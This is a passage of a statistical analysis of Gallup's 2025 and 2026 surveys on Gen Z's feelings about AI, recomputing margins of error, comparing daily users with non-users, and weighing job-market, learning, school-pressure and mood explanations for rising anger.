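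Gallup doesn't publish its design effects separately, but they can be calculated from its margins of error, which include them. For a result of 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), where *n* is the effective sample size, so *n* = 0.25 × (1.96/margin)².

- **2025:** 0.25 × (1.96/0.024)² ≈ 1,667, and 3,465/1,667 ≈ 2.1
- **2026:** 0.25 × (1.96/0.036)² ≈ 741, and 1,572/741 ≈ 2.1

Each survey was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample less than half its size. A design effect of 2.1 would arise, for example, if a fifth of respondents had weights of about 3.1 and the rest had weights of about 0.5. Correcting a modest shortage of men would take much lighter weighting, but this amount is normal for the series. The same calculation gives a design effect of about 1.9 for the 4,157 people in the Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Zers Envision a Bright Future Ahead but Feel Ill-Prepared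 for it* (2024) and 2.1 for the 3,793 people in the May 2025 survey.

### The rise in anger

The standard error measures the typical size of a chance error. For the difference between two independent percentages, it is:

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares in the two years, written as decimals, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the effective sample sizes. For anger:

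- **2025:** 0.22 × 0.78 / 1,667 = 0.000103
- **2026:** 0.31 × 0.69 / 741 = 0.000289
- **Sum:** 0.000392, whose square root is 0.0198, or 1.98 points

Multiplying 1.98 by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 3.9 points. Anger rose by 9 points, so the true rise was plausibly between about 5 and 13 points. If the true share had stayed the same, a difference this large would appear in fewer than 1 in 100,000 pairs of such surveys.

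The survey provides much stronger evidence that anger rose than that it rose by 9 points. Almost three quarters of the variance in the estimated change comes from the smaller 2026 sample. If Gallup had surveyed 3,465 people in 2026, as it did in 2025, the margin of error for the change would have been about 3.0 points.

### The other three emotions

The same calculation gives these results for all four emotions:

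| Emotion | Change in points | Margin for the change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | +9 | ±3.9 | up 5.1 to up 12.9 |
| Excited | −14 | ±3.8 | down 17.8 to down 10.2 |
| Hopeful | −9 | ±3.5 | down 12.5 to down 5.5 |
| Anxious | +1 | ±4.3 | down 3.3 to up 5.3 |

A change is statistically significant at the 95% level if its confidence interval does not include zero. Three of the four changes meet that standard, which matches Gallup's own conclusion.

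Anxiety is the exception, because the interval for its change includes zero. Anxiety could have fallen by 3 points or risen by 5, which is more than half the measured rise in anger. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) states that "one cannot assert" that a real change has occurred when an interval includes zero. "Steady" here means that the surveys detected no change, though one may have occurred. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either side of the estimate would take roughly 9,800 respondents in each year.

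The contrast between rising anger and steady anxiety needs its own test, because one change can be significant and another not even when the two are close in size. Anger rose 8 points more than anxiety. About 16% of Gen Z felt both emotions in 2025. Even if the two feelings were unrelated in 2026, the margin of error for that 8-point gap would be about 5.5 points. Since angry people are more likely to be anxious, the true margin is probably smaller. So anger very likely rose more than anxiety.

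Testing many questions also produces false alarms, because about 1 in 20 questions on which opinion hadn't changed would still show a significant change at the 95% level. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* similarly explains that about 30 of the 590 national polls of the 2012 presidential race would be expected to miss the true figure by more than their margin, and that such outliers often attract the most attention. A common correction for testing four emotions would widen the margin for anger from 3.9 to 4.9 points, still far below the 9-point change.

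Gallup's descriptions of the changes don't always agree with this test. Gallup wrote that concerns about critical thinking are "not significantly different than in 2025", but the share who expected AI to harm it fell by 7 points, more than the margin of about 4.3 for that change. Gallup may have meant the share who expected AI to help, which rose by only 3 points. Gallup also wrote that K-12 students had become "more convinced" that they would need AI skills for education after high school, because the share who agreed rose from 47% to 52%. The margins for students were 3.3 and 5.4 points, which makes the margin for that change about 6.3, so the 5-point rise could easily be due to chance.

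### What the calculation assumes

Because the published percentages are rounded, the measured rise in anger could have been anything from 8 to 10 points. The interval would start at about 4 points if the rise was 8, and end at about 14 if it was 10. Rounding in the published margins changes the margin for anger by less than a tenth of a point.

These intervals use one design effect for every question, but the true design effect can differ between questions, depending on how the answers relate to the weights. Langer Research notes that the usual estimate assumes no relationship, which it treats as the worst case, but also leaves out any variance from complex sampling. Design effects also vary between groups, and Gallup's 2025 margins imply about 1.7 for students and 2.3 for adults. However, the design effect for anger would have to be about 11 in both years, instead of 2.1, before the interval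 included zero.

The formula assumes that the two samples are independent, meaning that who is in one doesn't affect who is in the other. If some panel members answered both surveys, the samples would share some of their chance errors, and the comparison would be more precise than the formula indicates.

*Dynamic Mini Max Design and Sequential HB Inference for Repeated Surveys* (2026) accounts for this through the covariance, which measures how far the errors in the two surveys move together. The covariance depends on how many people answered both surveys and how stable their answers were. If half of the 2026 respondents had also answered in 2025, with a correlation of 0.5 between their answers about anger, the margin for the change would shrink from 3.9 points to about 3.6.

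The actual overlap is unknown, so the calculations here leave it out. *Bayesian Seasonal Adjustment for Survey Time Series* (2026) does the same with Australia's labor force survey, because the national statistics bureau doesn't release the covariances, and describes the choice as conservative. For a change between two surveys, ignoring the overlap makes the margin of error too wide, if anything.

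A narrower margin of error would still not account for any bias from people answering the survey more than once. In the monthly survey used to estimate the US unemployment rate, for example, the estimated rate is highest among households answering for the first time, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics.

### Daily users

The margins are much wider for smaller groups. Daily users made up 19% of Gen Z in 2025 and 22% in 2026, or roughly 660 and 350 respondents, though these counts are approximate because the percentages are weighted. If the design effects are the same as for the full samples, the effective sample sizes are only about 317 and 163.

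In 2026, 18% of daily users said AI makes them angry. Gallup didn't publish the 2025 figure, but if it was also close to 18%, the margin of error for the change is about 7 points. Gallup could therefore describe daily users' anger as "statistically similar" even if the measured share had risen by 6 points.

The surveys could also miss a larger rise, because the measured change might be smaller than the true one. If anger among daily users had really risen from 9% to 18%, the same 9 points as in Gen Z as a whole, two surveys of this size would still have about a one-in-four chance of finding no significant change. Gallup's result is therefore weak evidence that anger didn't rise among daily users.

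The larger changes among daily users exceed sampling error. Excitement fell by 18 points, with an interval of about 9 to 27. Hopefulness fell by 11 points, but the interval runs from about 2 to 20, so the true fall could have been very small. Anxiety went from 29% to 28%, and the true change could be anything from a 9-point fall to an 8-point rise.

### Errors outside the margin

Hrynowski told CBS Boston that swings of seven to 10 points in a year are "not just noise in the numbers" (CBS News, *Why are more young people angry about AI?*, 2026). He is right about Gen Z as a whole, since sampling error is unlikely to produce a change of more than 4.3 points on any question put to all respondents. But a 7-point swing among daily users could easily be sampling error.

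The margin of error doesn't include errors from problems with the questions or with who answers, and AAPOR warns that nobody can calculate an overall margin that does. These errors often affect estimates of change less than they affect single percentages. For example, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that errors of this kind in its own survey have little effect on estimates of relative change from month to month.

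That reassurance doesn't apply to any effect of the new curiosity item, which would appear only in the second year. A larger sample wouldn't reduce that effect.

Election polls give a rough idea of how large the total error can be, because they can be checked against the actual vote. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a 2016 study of 4,221 late-campaign polls, which put the real margin at 6 to 7 points, about twice the 3 points pollsters typically report. The comparison is loose, since election pollsters must also guess who will vote, and the study measured errors in single polls, not in changes between them.

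Doubling the margins for Gallup's changes is still a useful check. Anger would then have risen by between 1 and 17 points, hopefulness would have fallen by between 2 and 16, and excitement by between 6 and 22, so all three changes would remain significant. The rise in anger is the least secure, because its interval would include zero if the true margin were about 2.3 times the calculated one, compared with 2.6 times for hopefulness and 3.7 times for excitement.

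## Which young people changed

Daily AI users and people who never use AI answered so differently in 2026 that the overall figures describe neither group well. The share who felt angry about AI was 41 percentage points higher among non-users than among daily users, more than four times the one-year rise across Gen Z as a whole.

| AI makes me ... | Daily users (22% of Gen Z) | Everyone in between (about 60%) | Non-users (19%) |
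|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 69% | about 48% | 28% |
| Excited | 44% | about 19% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 38% | about 15% | 2% |
| Anxious | 28% | about 41% | 60% |
| Angry | 18% | about 26% | 59% |

The figures for daily users and non-users are Gallup's. The middle column covers people who use AI weekly, monthly or every few months, and its figures are estimates from subtraction.

### Where the anger lies

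How much a group adds to the overall 31% depends on its size as well as on how angry it is:

- **Daily users:** 22% of Gen Z × 18% angry = 4.0 points
- **Non-users:** 19% of Gen Z × 59% angry = 11.2 points
- **Everyone in between:** 31 − 4.0 − 11.2 = 15.8 points

The people in between are about 60% of Gen Z, so 15.8 percentage points means about 26% of them were angry. Gallup rounds its percentages (the shares for frequency of use add up to 101%), so the result could be from about 25% to 28%, even before sampling error.

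About a fifth of Gen Z doesn't use AI, compared with more than a third of those who feel angry about it. But nearly two thirds of the angry group use AI at least every few months, so Hrynowski was right to tell The 74 that Gen Z doesn't simply divide into people who love AI and people who avoid it.

Anxiety rises fairly steadily across the table as use declines, but most of the rise in anger is between the middle group and non-users. The middle group was 8 points angrier than daily users and 33 points less angry than non-users. Some of this pattern could come from grouping weekly users with people who use AI a few times a year. But even if weekly users were no angrier than daily users, about 34% of the occasional users would be angry, still far below the 59% of non-users. Strong anger seems to be linked more to not using AI at all than to using it rarely.

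### How each group's feelings compare with 2025

Gallup published fewer of these figures for 2025, but enough to show how excitement changed. Among daily users, excitement fell 18 points from about 62%, and hopefulness fell 11 points from about 49%. Among non-users, excitement fell 6 points, from 10% to 4%, slightly more than the roughly 4.5 points that sampling error could explain.

In 2025, 36% of Gen Z were excited about AI. Daily users made up 11.8 of those 36 points and non-users 2.1, so the same subtraction as before leaves 22.1 points for everyone in between. About 37% of this middle group was excited in 2025, compared with about 19% in 2026. That is about as large a fall as among daily users, and because the middle group is so large, it accounts for roughly three quarters of the fall in Gen Z as a whole. Gallup found that even among people who used AI no more than monthly, 30% were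 excited in 2025, well above the 2026 figure for the whole middle group, which includes weekly users.

Anxiety barely changed in the middle group (from about 40% to 41%) or among daily users. Among non-users it rose from 55% to 60%, but the margin of error for that change is nearly 10 points.

Press coverage paid more attention to daily users. In a Fortune commentary, *Gen Z turning its back on AI isn’t irrational*, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote that the more young people engage with AI, "the worse they feel about it", and stressed that daily users' feelings had fallen further than those of non-users. The first claim is backwards, since daily users gave more favorable answers than non-users on all five emotions. The second is true of excitement in percentage points, but non-users started at 10% and could not have fallen by 18 points, as daily users did. In relative terms, non-users' excitement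 fell by more than half, compared with less than a third for daily users.

### Whether daily users became angrier

Gallup has given conflicting accounts of whether frequent AI users' feelings became more negative. The detailed findings in its 2026 report describe daily users' anxiety and anger as "statistically similar" to 2025, but the closing section says negative sentiment "is rising even among frequent users". Hrynowski went further, telling The 74 that the "super user group" is much less excited, much less hopeful, "and they are more angry". Gallup's news article repeats the finding of no significant change, and its closing section leaves out the statement about frequent users.

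These statements could all come from the same numbers. Daily users' anger may have risen by a few points in the sample, less than the margin of about 7 points, and Hrynowski may have been describing that raw difference. The report might also count weekly users as "frequent users," and their anger could have risen more clearly. The report can't have meant that anxiety rose among daily users, because their anxiety fell by a point.

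The published findings therefore don't settle whether daily users became angrier. Gallup could resolve part of the dispute by publishing the share of daily users who were angry in 2025.

Whatever share of daily users felt angry in 2025, they can explain less than half of the rise in Gen Z's anger. They accounted for 4 of the 31 percentage points in 2026, so they could have added at most 4 of the 9 new points, and only if none of them had been angry in 2025. If the share of daily users who felt angry had doubled from 9% to 18%, they would have added about 2 points. If it had been 18% in both years, the share among everyone else would have risen from about 23% to about 35%.

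### Why using AI may not improve feelings about it

Gallup calls frequency of use the "strongest predictor of positive sentiment toward AI". This means that a young person who uses AI daily probably feels fairly positive about it, but it doesn't show that the use came first. People who dislike AI may avoid it.

In 2025, Gallup left open the similar question of whether young people used AI more because they expected it to help them, or noticed its benefits because they used it more. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), which analyzes a Pew Research Center survey, faces the same difficulty with Americans' general attitudes to AI. A survey taken at one point in time can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of the attitudes that led people to use it.

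There is some evidence that students who feel negatively about AI avoid it. For *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), researchers asked students at a liberal arts college what had led them to try AI or made them hesitate. Among students whose comments were negative, 69% to 85% had used AI during the semester, depending on how negative they were, compared with 87% to 100% of those whose comments were positive. However, only about half of the respondents answered that question, and most of those with negative comments still used AI. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a study of computing students at several institutions, also found that heavier users generally felt more positive. This makes the link between use and feelings more credible, but adds no evidence about which influences the other.

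Parents could also influence both how often teenagers use AI and how they feel about it. Gallup found that K-12 students use AI much more often if their parents do, and teenagers whose parents are keen on AI might pick up the enthusiasm along with the habit. If so, getting other teenagers to use AI more often would do little to improve their feelings about it.

Hrynowski told Walsh that students become a little less anxious and angry, and a little more excited and hopeful, when a trusted adult such as a teacher shows them a good way to use AI. The idea is reasonable, but to test it, researchers would need to measure the same students' feelings before and after the guidance, ideally alongside a randomly chosen group that didn't get it.

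Fewer studies follow the same people over time, and one that does fits poorly with the idea that people warm to AI as they use it more. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) tracked 114 people for more than a year. Their average rating of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, while their positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65. Their negative attitudes also fell, so they seem to have become more indifferent, unlike Gen Z. The sample is small and not specific to young people, and feeling dependent on AI isn't the same as using it often, but the study does show that people can come to rely on AI more while liking it less.

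### People who move between groups

Comparing daily users in 2025 with daily users in 2026 is also difficult because they aren't all the same people. Someone might start using AI every day because a job requires it, without feeling any differently about it. If these new daily users are less excited about AI than existing ones, the group's overall excitement falls even though nobody's feelings have changed.

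Newcomers to daily use could account for some of the 18-point drop in excitement among daily users, but probably not all of it. If established daily users were still 62% excited in 2026 and newcomers were 37% excited, like the middle group in 2025, newcomers would have to make up about 72% of daily users to bring the combined figure down to 44%. That much turnover seems unlikely in a year when the group grew only from 19% to 22% of Gen Z, so many established daily users probably lost some excitement.

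Movement between groups could also hide a rise in anger. A daily user who becomes angry and cuts back to once a month is then counted in the middle group, and one who gives up AI entirely is counted among non-users. Steady anger among daily users therefore doesn't rule out a good deal of anger among people who used AI daily a year earlier.

### Age, sex, race and schooling

The published evidence on age in 2026 consists of two statements without percentages. Hrynowski told Axios that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest, and connected this with entry-level jobs. The Up and Up's *ai anxiety core*, an issue of a newsletter about Gen Z, reported that 14- to 21-year-olds use AI more regularly than those aged 22 and over and are less anxious about it. (The newsletter's author receives support from the Walton Family Foundation.)

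Both statements are plausible, since adults were much more anxious than students in 2025. But they describe who felt worst in 2026, and that group may not have changed the most. The oldest may also have been the angriest in 2025. The overall rise of 9 points could have come from a 9-point rise at every age, or from a rise of 13 or 14 points only among adults no longer in school, who make up about two thirds of the generation.

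Gallup last published a comparison of emotions by sex and race in 2025. It reported that women, adults, and White and multiracial respondents were more likely to be anxious than excited, while the reverse was true of men, K-12 students, and Asian and Black respondents. Since anxiety led excitement by 20 points across Gen Z in 2026, some of the groups that were more excited in 2025 are probably now more anxious than excited, but Gallup hasn't said which.

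Its figures on use are more complete. The table shows the share of each group who used AI at least weekly.

| Group | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 65% | about 60% |
| Black | 52% | 57% |
| Hispanic | 45% | 52% |
| White | 42% | 47% |
| Male | 51% | 54% |
| Female | 44% | 50% |
| K-12 students | 53% in high school, 41% in middle school | 56% |
| Adults | 45% | 48% |

If the design effects for these groups are similar to those for the full samples, none of the changes between the years is clearly larger than sampling error. The 4-point gap between the sexes in 2026 could also be due to chance, although Gallup reports it as a difference. The 8-point gap between students and adults is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 7 points.

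The table shows how much each group uses AI, which is a poor guide to how its feelings changed. In 2025, groups that used AI more also liked it more. But in 2026, excitement fell sharply both among daily users and among people who use AI less often.

In 2026, Gallup came closer to measuring attitudes when it asked how likely it was that AI designed to complete tasks faster would make learning harder in the future. Younger, male and Black respondents answered "very likely" much less often than others. This resembles the 2025 pattern in emotions, but a person can expect AI to harm learning without being angry about it.

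There is even less information about schooling. The Up and Up reported that men and college-educated employees are the most likely to use AI at work. Gallup's report doesn't compare the feelings of college students, graduates and people who never went to college.

### The missing breakdowns

Walsh noted that Gallup didn't break down the change in emotions between K-12 students and older members of Gen Z. The report doesn't break it down by sex, race, income or employment either. The only breakdown of emotions it gives is by how often people use AI, and the comparison with 2025 for those groups is incomplete.

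Small samples are a good reason to leave out some of these results. A racial group making up 15% of the sample would have about 236 respondents in 2026. The margin of error for a change in the share of that group who feel angry about AI would be about 10 points, so even a rise as large as the national one could be due to chance.

The samples of students and adults, though, are large enough to detect a 9-point rise in anger. Based on Gallup's published margins of error for the two groups, a change in anger would have a margin of about 6 points among students and 5 among adults. A 9-point rise would also exceed the margin for men and for women, which would be about 5.5 points each if each made up half the sample. Gallup could therefore use answers it already has to test whether the anger grew mainly among adults.

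## Possible reasons for the change

Gallup didn't ask young people why their feelings about AI had changed, so every explanation is an inference from their other answers or from events outside the survey. Researchers and commentators mostly point to worse job prospects, doubts about AI's effect on learning, pressure to use it, or general distrust and pessimism. A complete explanation would have to account for large drops in excitement and hope, a rise in anger, and no clear change in anxiety.

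### Jobs

Hrynowski's working theory is that older students feel AI is taking the jobs they trained for. He told Axios that people in mid-career may be "playing around with AI" without feeling as threatened by it as Gen Z does.

Gallup's closest evidence on the reasons for the change comes from a question for workers. Among employed members of Gen Z, the share who think AI's risks in the workforce outweigh its benefits rose from 37% to 48%. The share who think the benefits are greater fell from 20% to 15%, and the share who see the two as about equal fell from roughly 43% to 37%. The 11-point rise is too large to put down to chance. The margin of error for a change is about 5.7 points for all Gen Z adults, and it would have to be almost twice that for workers alone to account for the rise.

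A change of wording could matter more than the one-point difference between the 2025 figures in Gallup's two reports. The question in the 2025 chart refers to AI "in the workplace", while the answers in the 2026 chart refer to AI "in the workforce". "Workplace" brings to mind mistakes at one's own desk, while "workforce" brings to mind jobs disappearing across the economy. If the questionnaire changed in the same way, the new word could account for some of the rise.

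It's also unclear which risks workers had in mind. In 2025, Gallup suggested they might be thinking of the quality of AI's output. But the share who most trust work done without AI rose only from 64% to 69%, within the margin of error. Distrust of the output apparently grew less than the sense of risk, so workers may well have had other worries too, and losing their jobs is an obvious possibility.

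Even so, the shift in workers' opinions is probably too small to explain the 9-point rise in anger by itself. Suppose workers who see more risk than benefit are 40 points more likely to be angry than other workers, which is about the gap between people who never use AI and those who use it daily. If 11 in every 100 workers joined the wary group and became as angry as the rest of it, anger among workers would rise by 11% of 40 points, or 4.4 points. A 9-point rise would require a gap of about 82 points. Workers who were already wary, or people outside the workforce, must have become angrier too.

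Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* (2026) reports that 42% of students working toward a bachelor's degree had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI. Only 13% had thought about it a great deal, and in response to a separate question, 13% said they had made such a change. Among students working toward a two-year associate degree, 56% had given it at least a fair amount of thought and 19% had changed.

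These figures come from a single survey in October 2025, so they can't show whether concern was growing. The respondents were aged 18 to 59 and came from an online panel that anyone could join, unlike the Gallup Panel. Changing majors because of AI may not be a sign of fear, since a student might switch to work with AI. Men were more likely than women to have switched (21% compared with 12%), although in the 2025 Gen Z survey it was women who were more often anxious than excited.

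Young Americans' view of the job market has worsened quickly. In Gallup's *Young Americans' Job Market Pessimism Stands Out Globally* (2026), the share of Americans aged 15 to 34 who said it was a good time to find a job locally fell from 70% in 2023 to 55% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The declines were steepest among young women, the most educated and people without full-time jobs. Gallup suggests that AI may be part of the reason but says it didn't measure this directly. There is reason to doubt this explanation, because young Americans were even more pessimistic in the early 2010s, long before ChatGPT, and young people in other wealthy countries, where AI is also available, have stayed about as optimistic as before.

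### What the hiring research shows

Research on employment gives young people some reason to worry. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or help with. It finds no widespread job loss, but an employment gap of 19% for young workers in highly exposed occupations.

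*The Capability Transfer* (2026) gives figures for that gap. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers in the same occupations saw no comparable gap. The decline occurred only in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help workers do them. The payroll researchers treat this as an early warning and don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

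Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that in the industries and states most exposed to AI, hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, and their employment fell 12% over the next ten quarters. The paper attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment to monetary policy, so monetary policy doesn't account for most of it.

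The main reason for caution is that young workers fell behind by similar amounts around two earlier recessions. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, measured how young workers' employment in exposed industries changed relative to other industries, then subtracted the same comparison for workers aged 35 to 44. By the end of 2025, young workers had lost about 16% on this measure. The same method showed losses of about 15% and 18% for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and their aftermath, which generative AI can't have caused.

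One difference is that older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier episodes, whereas recently their employment seems to have held up. In a second comparison, using a household survey up to September 2026, Meng and Chen find a loss of about 12%, but only 2% when they combine the data in another way. They conclude that the evidence is consistent with young people finding it harder to get into exposed jobs, but that they can't attribute this to AI.

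Studies of individual companies also disagree. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites a Harvard working paper covering 62 million workers, in which junior hiring fell by nearly 8% within six quarters at firms that adopted AI. Meng and Chen cite a Danish study that found no such effect, and another that linked the adoption of Copilot, a Microsoft AI tool, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. In *Class of 2026* (2026), the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, offers a simpler explanation for graduates' trouble, which is that employers in general are hiring few people.

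The dispute matters less for explaining anger, because people can blame AI for a bad job market whether or not it is responsible. Axios reported that unemployment among recent graduates was 5.7% in late 2025, which is above the national rate and very unusual. Graduates who can't find work and keep reading about AI could easily conclude that it is the reason.

The timing is a bigger difficulty. *The Capability Transfer* notes that the payroll gap was already 15% in data up to July 2025 and widened by only 4 more points over the following year. So most of the gap had probably opened by the time of the first Gallup survey or soon after it, when excitement was still much more common than anger. Feelings may have followed the news more closely than the jobs themselves, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the pattern in August 2025, between the two surveys.

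If jobs are the main cause, anger should have risen most among people who are looking for work or about to start, and least among 14-year-olds. Hrynowski's remark that the oldest are the angriest fits this, but testing it requires data on the change in anger by age and employment, which Gallup hasn't published.

### Learning and skill

Gallup's report is inconsistent about how much doubts about learning explain the change. In a heading, Gallup says Gen Z's growing skepticism "may be related to" concerns about work and learning, but in the summary it describes such concerns as "underlying" the skepticism. The 74 went further and described young people as angrier, "citing concerns" about their cognitive abilities and careers. Respondents expressed those concerns but did not give them as reasons for their anger.

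The table shows what young people expected AI to do for them in each year, from Gallup's 2025 report and Gallup's 2026 article.

| Belief about AI | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can help people work faster | 66% | 56% | −10 |
| Can help people learn faster | 53% | 46% | −7 |
| Will help them come up with new ideas | 42% | 31% | −11 |
| Will hurt their ability to do so | 36% | 38% | +2 |
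| Will help them find accurate information | 43% | 37% | −6 |
| Will hurt their ability to do so | 38% | 39% | +1 |
| Will help them think carefully about information | 22% | 25% | +3 |
| Will hurt their ability to do so | 49% | 42% | −7 |

Many young people stopped expecting AI to help them, but the share who expect it to do harm barely rose. The share who expect neither help nor harm rose from about 22% to 31% for new ideas and from about 19% to 24% for finding information. This looks like disappointment, which is a natural explanation for losing excitement and hope. It's a weaker explanation for anger, since people who think AI makes no difference to their ideas have little reason to be angry about that.

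The answers about careful thinking are even harder to reconcile with the rise in anger. Harm to careful thinking was Gen Z's most common fear in 2025, and it became less common as anger rose. The share expecting harm exceeded the share expecting help by 27 points in 2025 and by 17 points a year later. Gallup calls this no significant change, but chance is unlikely to explain the fall in the share expecting harm. The design effect for this question would have to be about 5.6, instead of 2.1, for chance to be a reasonable explanation.

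People can also like AI while expecting it to weaken their thinking. In 2025, 43% of daily users told Gallup that AI would hurt their ability to think carefully, and 33% said it would help. Yet about 62% of daily users were excited about AI that year.

Research on AI's effects also does not seem to have made Gen Z more worried about harm to careful thinking. *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* (Stewart and Tanner, 2026), a commentary from the Brookings Institution think tank, describes several 2025 studies on AI and thinking. In one, from the MIT Media Lab, people who wrote an essay with a chatbot remembered it poorly and struggled to quote their own work. Another linked heavier AI use to lower critical thinking scores, especially among younger people. If publicity about such findings had alarmed Gen Z, the share expecting AI to harm careful thinking should have gone up.

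Eighty percent of respondents think AI is likely to make learning harder in the future, but more than half of them chose "somewhat likely", and Gallup published no 2025 figure for comparison. The question was also about AI designed mainly to complete tasks faster, the kind most likely to let students skip the work.

Gallup could test whether disappointment explains the lost excitement by comparing people who think AI speeds up their work with people who don't. If excitement held steady within each group, and fell overall only because the first group shrank, that would support the explanation. If excitement fell just as much among people who still think AI speeds up their work, something else must have made them less excited.

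### Pressure to use AI

A third possibility is that young people resent having AI pushed on them. Hrynowski told Walsh that schools and workplaces are adopting AI more while Gen Z is not, and that students feel they must get to know it even if it makes them angry. Julie Lee, a psychologist interviewed by CBS News, hears from young patients that the technology comes with a "just deal with it" attitude. An MIT student blamed AI companies, which she said were pushing their products on consumers with little oversight.

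The school figures partly fit this explanation. Gallup found that between 2025 and 2026, the share of K-12 students whose school has AI rules rose from 51% to 74%, and the share who can access AI tools on a school computer rose from 36% to 49%. Among students at schools with rules, the share allowed to use AI for schoolwork rose from 55% to 65%. That means about 28% of all K-12 students had a school that explicitly allowed AI in 2025 (51% × 55%), compared with about 48% in 2026 (74% × 65%). Weekly AI use across Gen Z, however, rose by only 4 points, which is within the margin of error.

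This explanation depends on people having to use AI, but neither report has a question about that. Students who are allowed to use AI can still decline, and in 2025 Gallup found that 22% of students attended a school that prohibited it. Even in 2026, only 28% said their school gave them AI tools for schoolwork.

School rules also can't explain much of the change among the roughly two thirds of Gen Z who have left school. For them the pressure would have to come mainly from college or work. In 2025, 39% of Gen Z workers told Gallup that their employer allowed AI and 55% said there were no rules about it. Hrynowski says employers have since become more likely to set policies, but the 2026 report has no matching figures.

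Hrynowski, by contrast, thinks guidance from teachers is associated with milder feelings about AI. If guidance softens feelings, the spread of school rules should have softened students' feelings, and most of the rise in anger should have come from adults. If students became just as angry as adults, either the rules contained little useful guidance or guidance has little effect.

Students seem to have gained confidence. The share who expect to know how to use AI in daily life after high school rose from 44% to 56%, about twice the margin of error for a change among students. In 2025, Gallup found that students whose schools banned AI were less confident about using it than students at schools with no clear policy. But students can be confident about using AI without liking it. Access to schools with AI rules also varied with wealth. About 66% of students in the wealthiest counties attended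 one that year, compared with 34% in the poorest. Milder feelings among students who get guidance could therefore partly reflect family income, or attending a school that has time to train its teachers.

A direct test would be to ask young people whether a school or employer had recently made them use AI when they preferred not to. If this pressure contributes to anger, people who say yes should be angrier than others who use AI just as often.

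### A wider mood

Gen Z's distrust of older technologies may also have spread to AI. Hrynowski suggested to The 74 that Gen Z's unease is related to what they have learned about the harms of social media. The article mentions two jury verdicts against social media companies, in New Mexico and California, but both came in March 2026, too late to have had much influence on a survey that ended on March 4.

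Stewart and Tanner describe the backlash against AI as part of a decade of falling trust in technology companies, and cite a 2023 analysis in which the youngest group lost confidence in those companies fastest. Many of the same companies now sell AI, which could explain why young people were ready to turn against it. But a slow decline doesn't easily explain a sudden change. The distrust already existed in March 2025, when 36% of Gen Z were excited about AI and only 22% were angry, so something else would have to explain why their feelings changed over the following year.

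Stewart and Tanner also propose causes that Gallup's published questions don't cover. Young people worry about the environmental cost of data centers, the large computing sites that AI runs on, and about AI replacing human relationships. Some regard AI-made material as "fake and deeply uncool". Some respondents may therefore have become less willing to *say* they were excited once their friends had started to look down on AI. The widely publicized booing of graduation speakers who praised AI happened in the spring of 2026, after the survey.

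Young adults may also have become less happy in general and are partly blaming AI. Gallup classes people as "thriving" if they rate their present life well and expect to do so in five years. In the Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Divide* (2025), 39% of Gen Z adults were thriving, down from 44% in 2024. The fall was mostly among women, from 46% to 37%, while the share of men thriving barely changed.

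The timing of the fall in adults' satisfaction with life doesn't match the change in feelings about AI. The figure had already fallen to 39% by May 2025, only two months after the first AI survey. The Walton Family Foundation's *2026 Voices of Gen Z Study* (2026) reports 38% for the next annual survey, which Gallup ran in May and June 2026 (Gallup, 2026). So adults' satisfaction with life hardly changed during roughly the period when anger about AI rose by 9 points. The earlier fall may not mean much either, since Gallup (2025) points out that 39% is close to the 41% of 2023 and that life ratings had fallen among US adults in general.

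A darker general mood should also have made more people anxious about AI, but the share who felt anxious did not rise. Gallup could test this explanation properly by asking the same people about AI, social media and their own lives. If anger about AI rose equally among people who are thriving and people who are struggling, unhappiness would be a poor explanation.

### Why anger might rise without anxiety

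Psychologists who study appraisal, or how people judge what a situation means for them, offer a possible explanation for this pattern. In their accounts, anger usually comes with a judgment that something wrong or unfair has happened and that somebody is to blame. Anxiety usually comes with uncertainty about whether something bad will happen and what to do about it. A student who wonders whether there will be any jobs in her field is likely to be anxious. If she later hears that a company has replaced its trainees with AI for what she thinks is no good reason, she is likely to be angry.

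On this reading, Gen Z became more certain that AI was doing harm and more certain who was responsible. That would fit the explanations based on jobs and pressure, where people have someone to blame, such as employers, schools or AI companies. It would fit disappointment less well, unless people felt that someone had misled them about what AI could do.

The survey can't confirm any of this, because Gallup didn't ask who was to blame or how certain people felt. Inferring a judgment from an emotion is unreliable, because people also get angry when they are merely frustrated, for instance by a customer service chatbot that doesn't put them through to a human. Anger and anxiety can occur together, as they did for nearly three quarters of angry respondents in 2025. Anxiety could have stayed steady overall because some people went from anxious to angry while others became anxious for the first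 time.

Researchers could start by asking an open question, "What about AI makes you angry?", and then sort the answers by whom respondents blame and whether they describe something that has already happened or something they fear.

### Why two surveys cannot rank the causes

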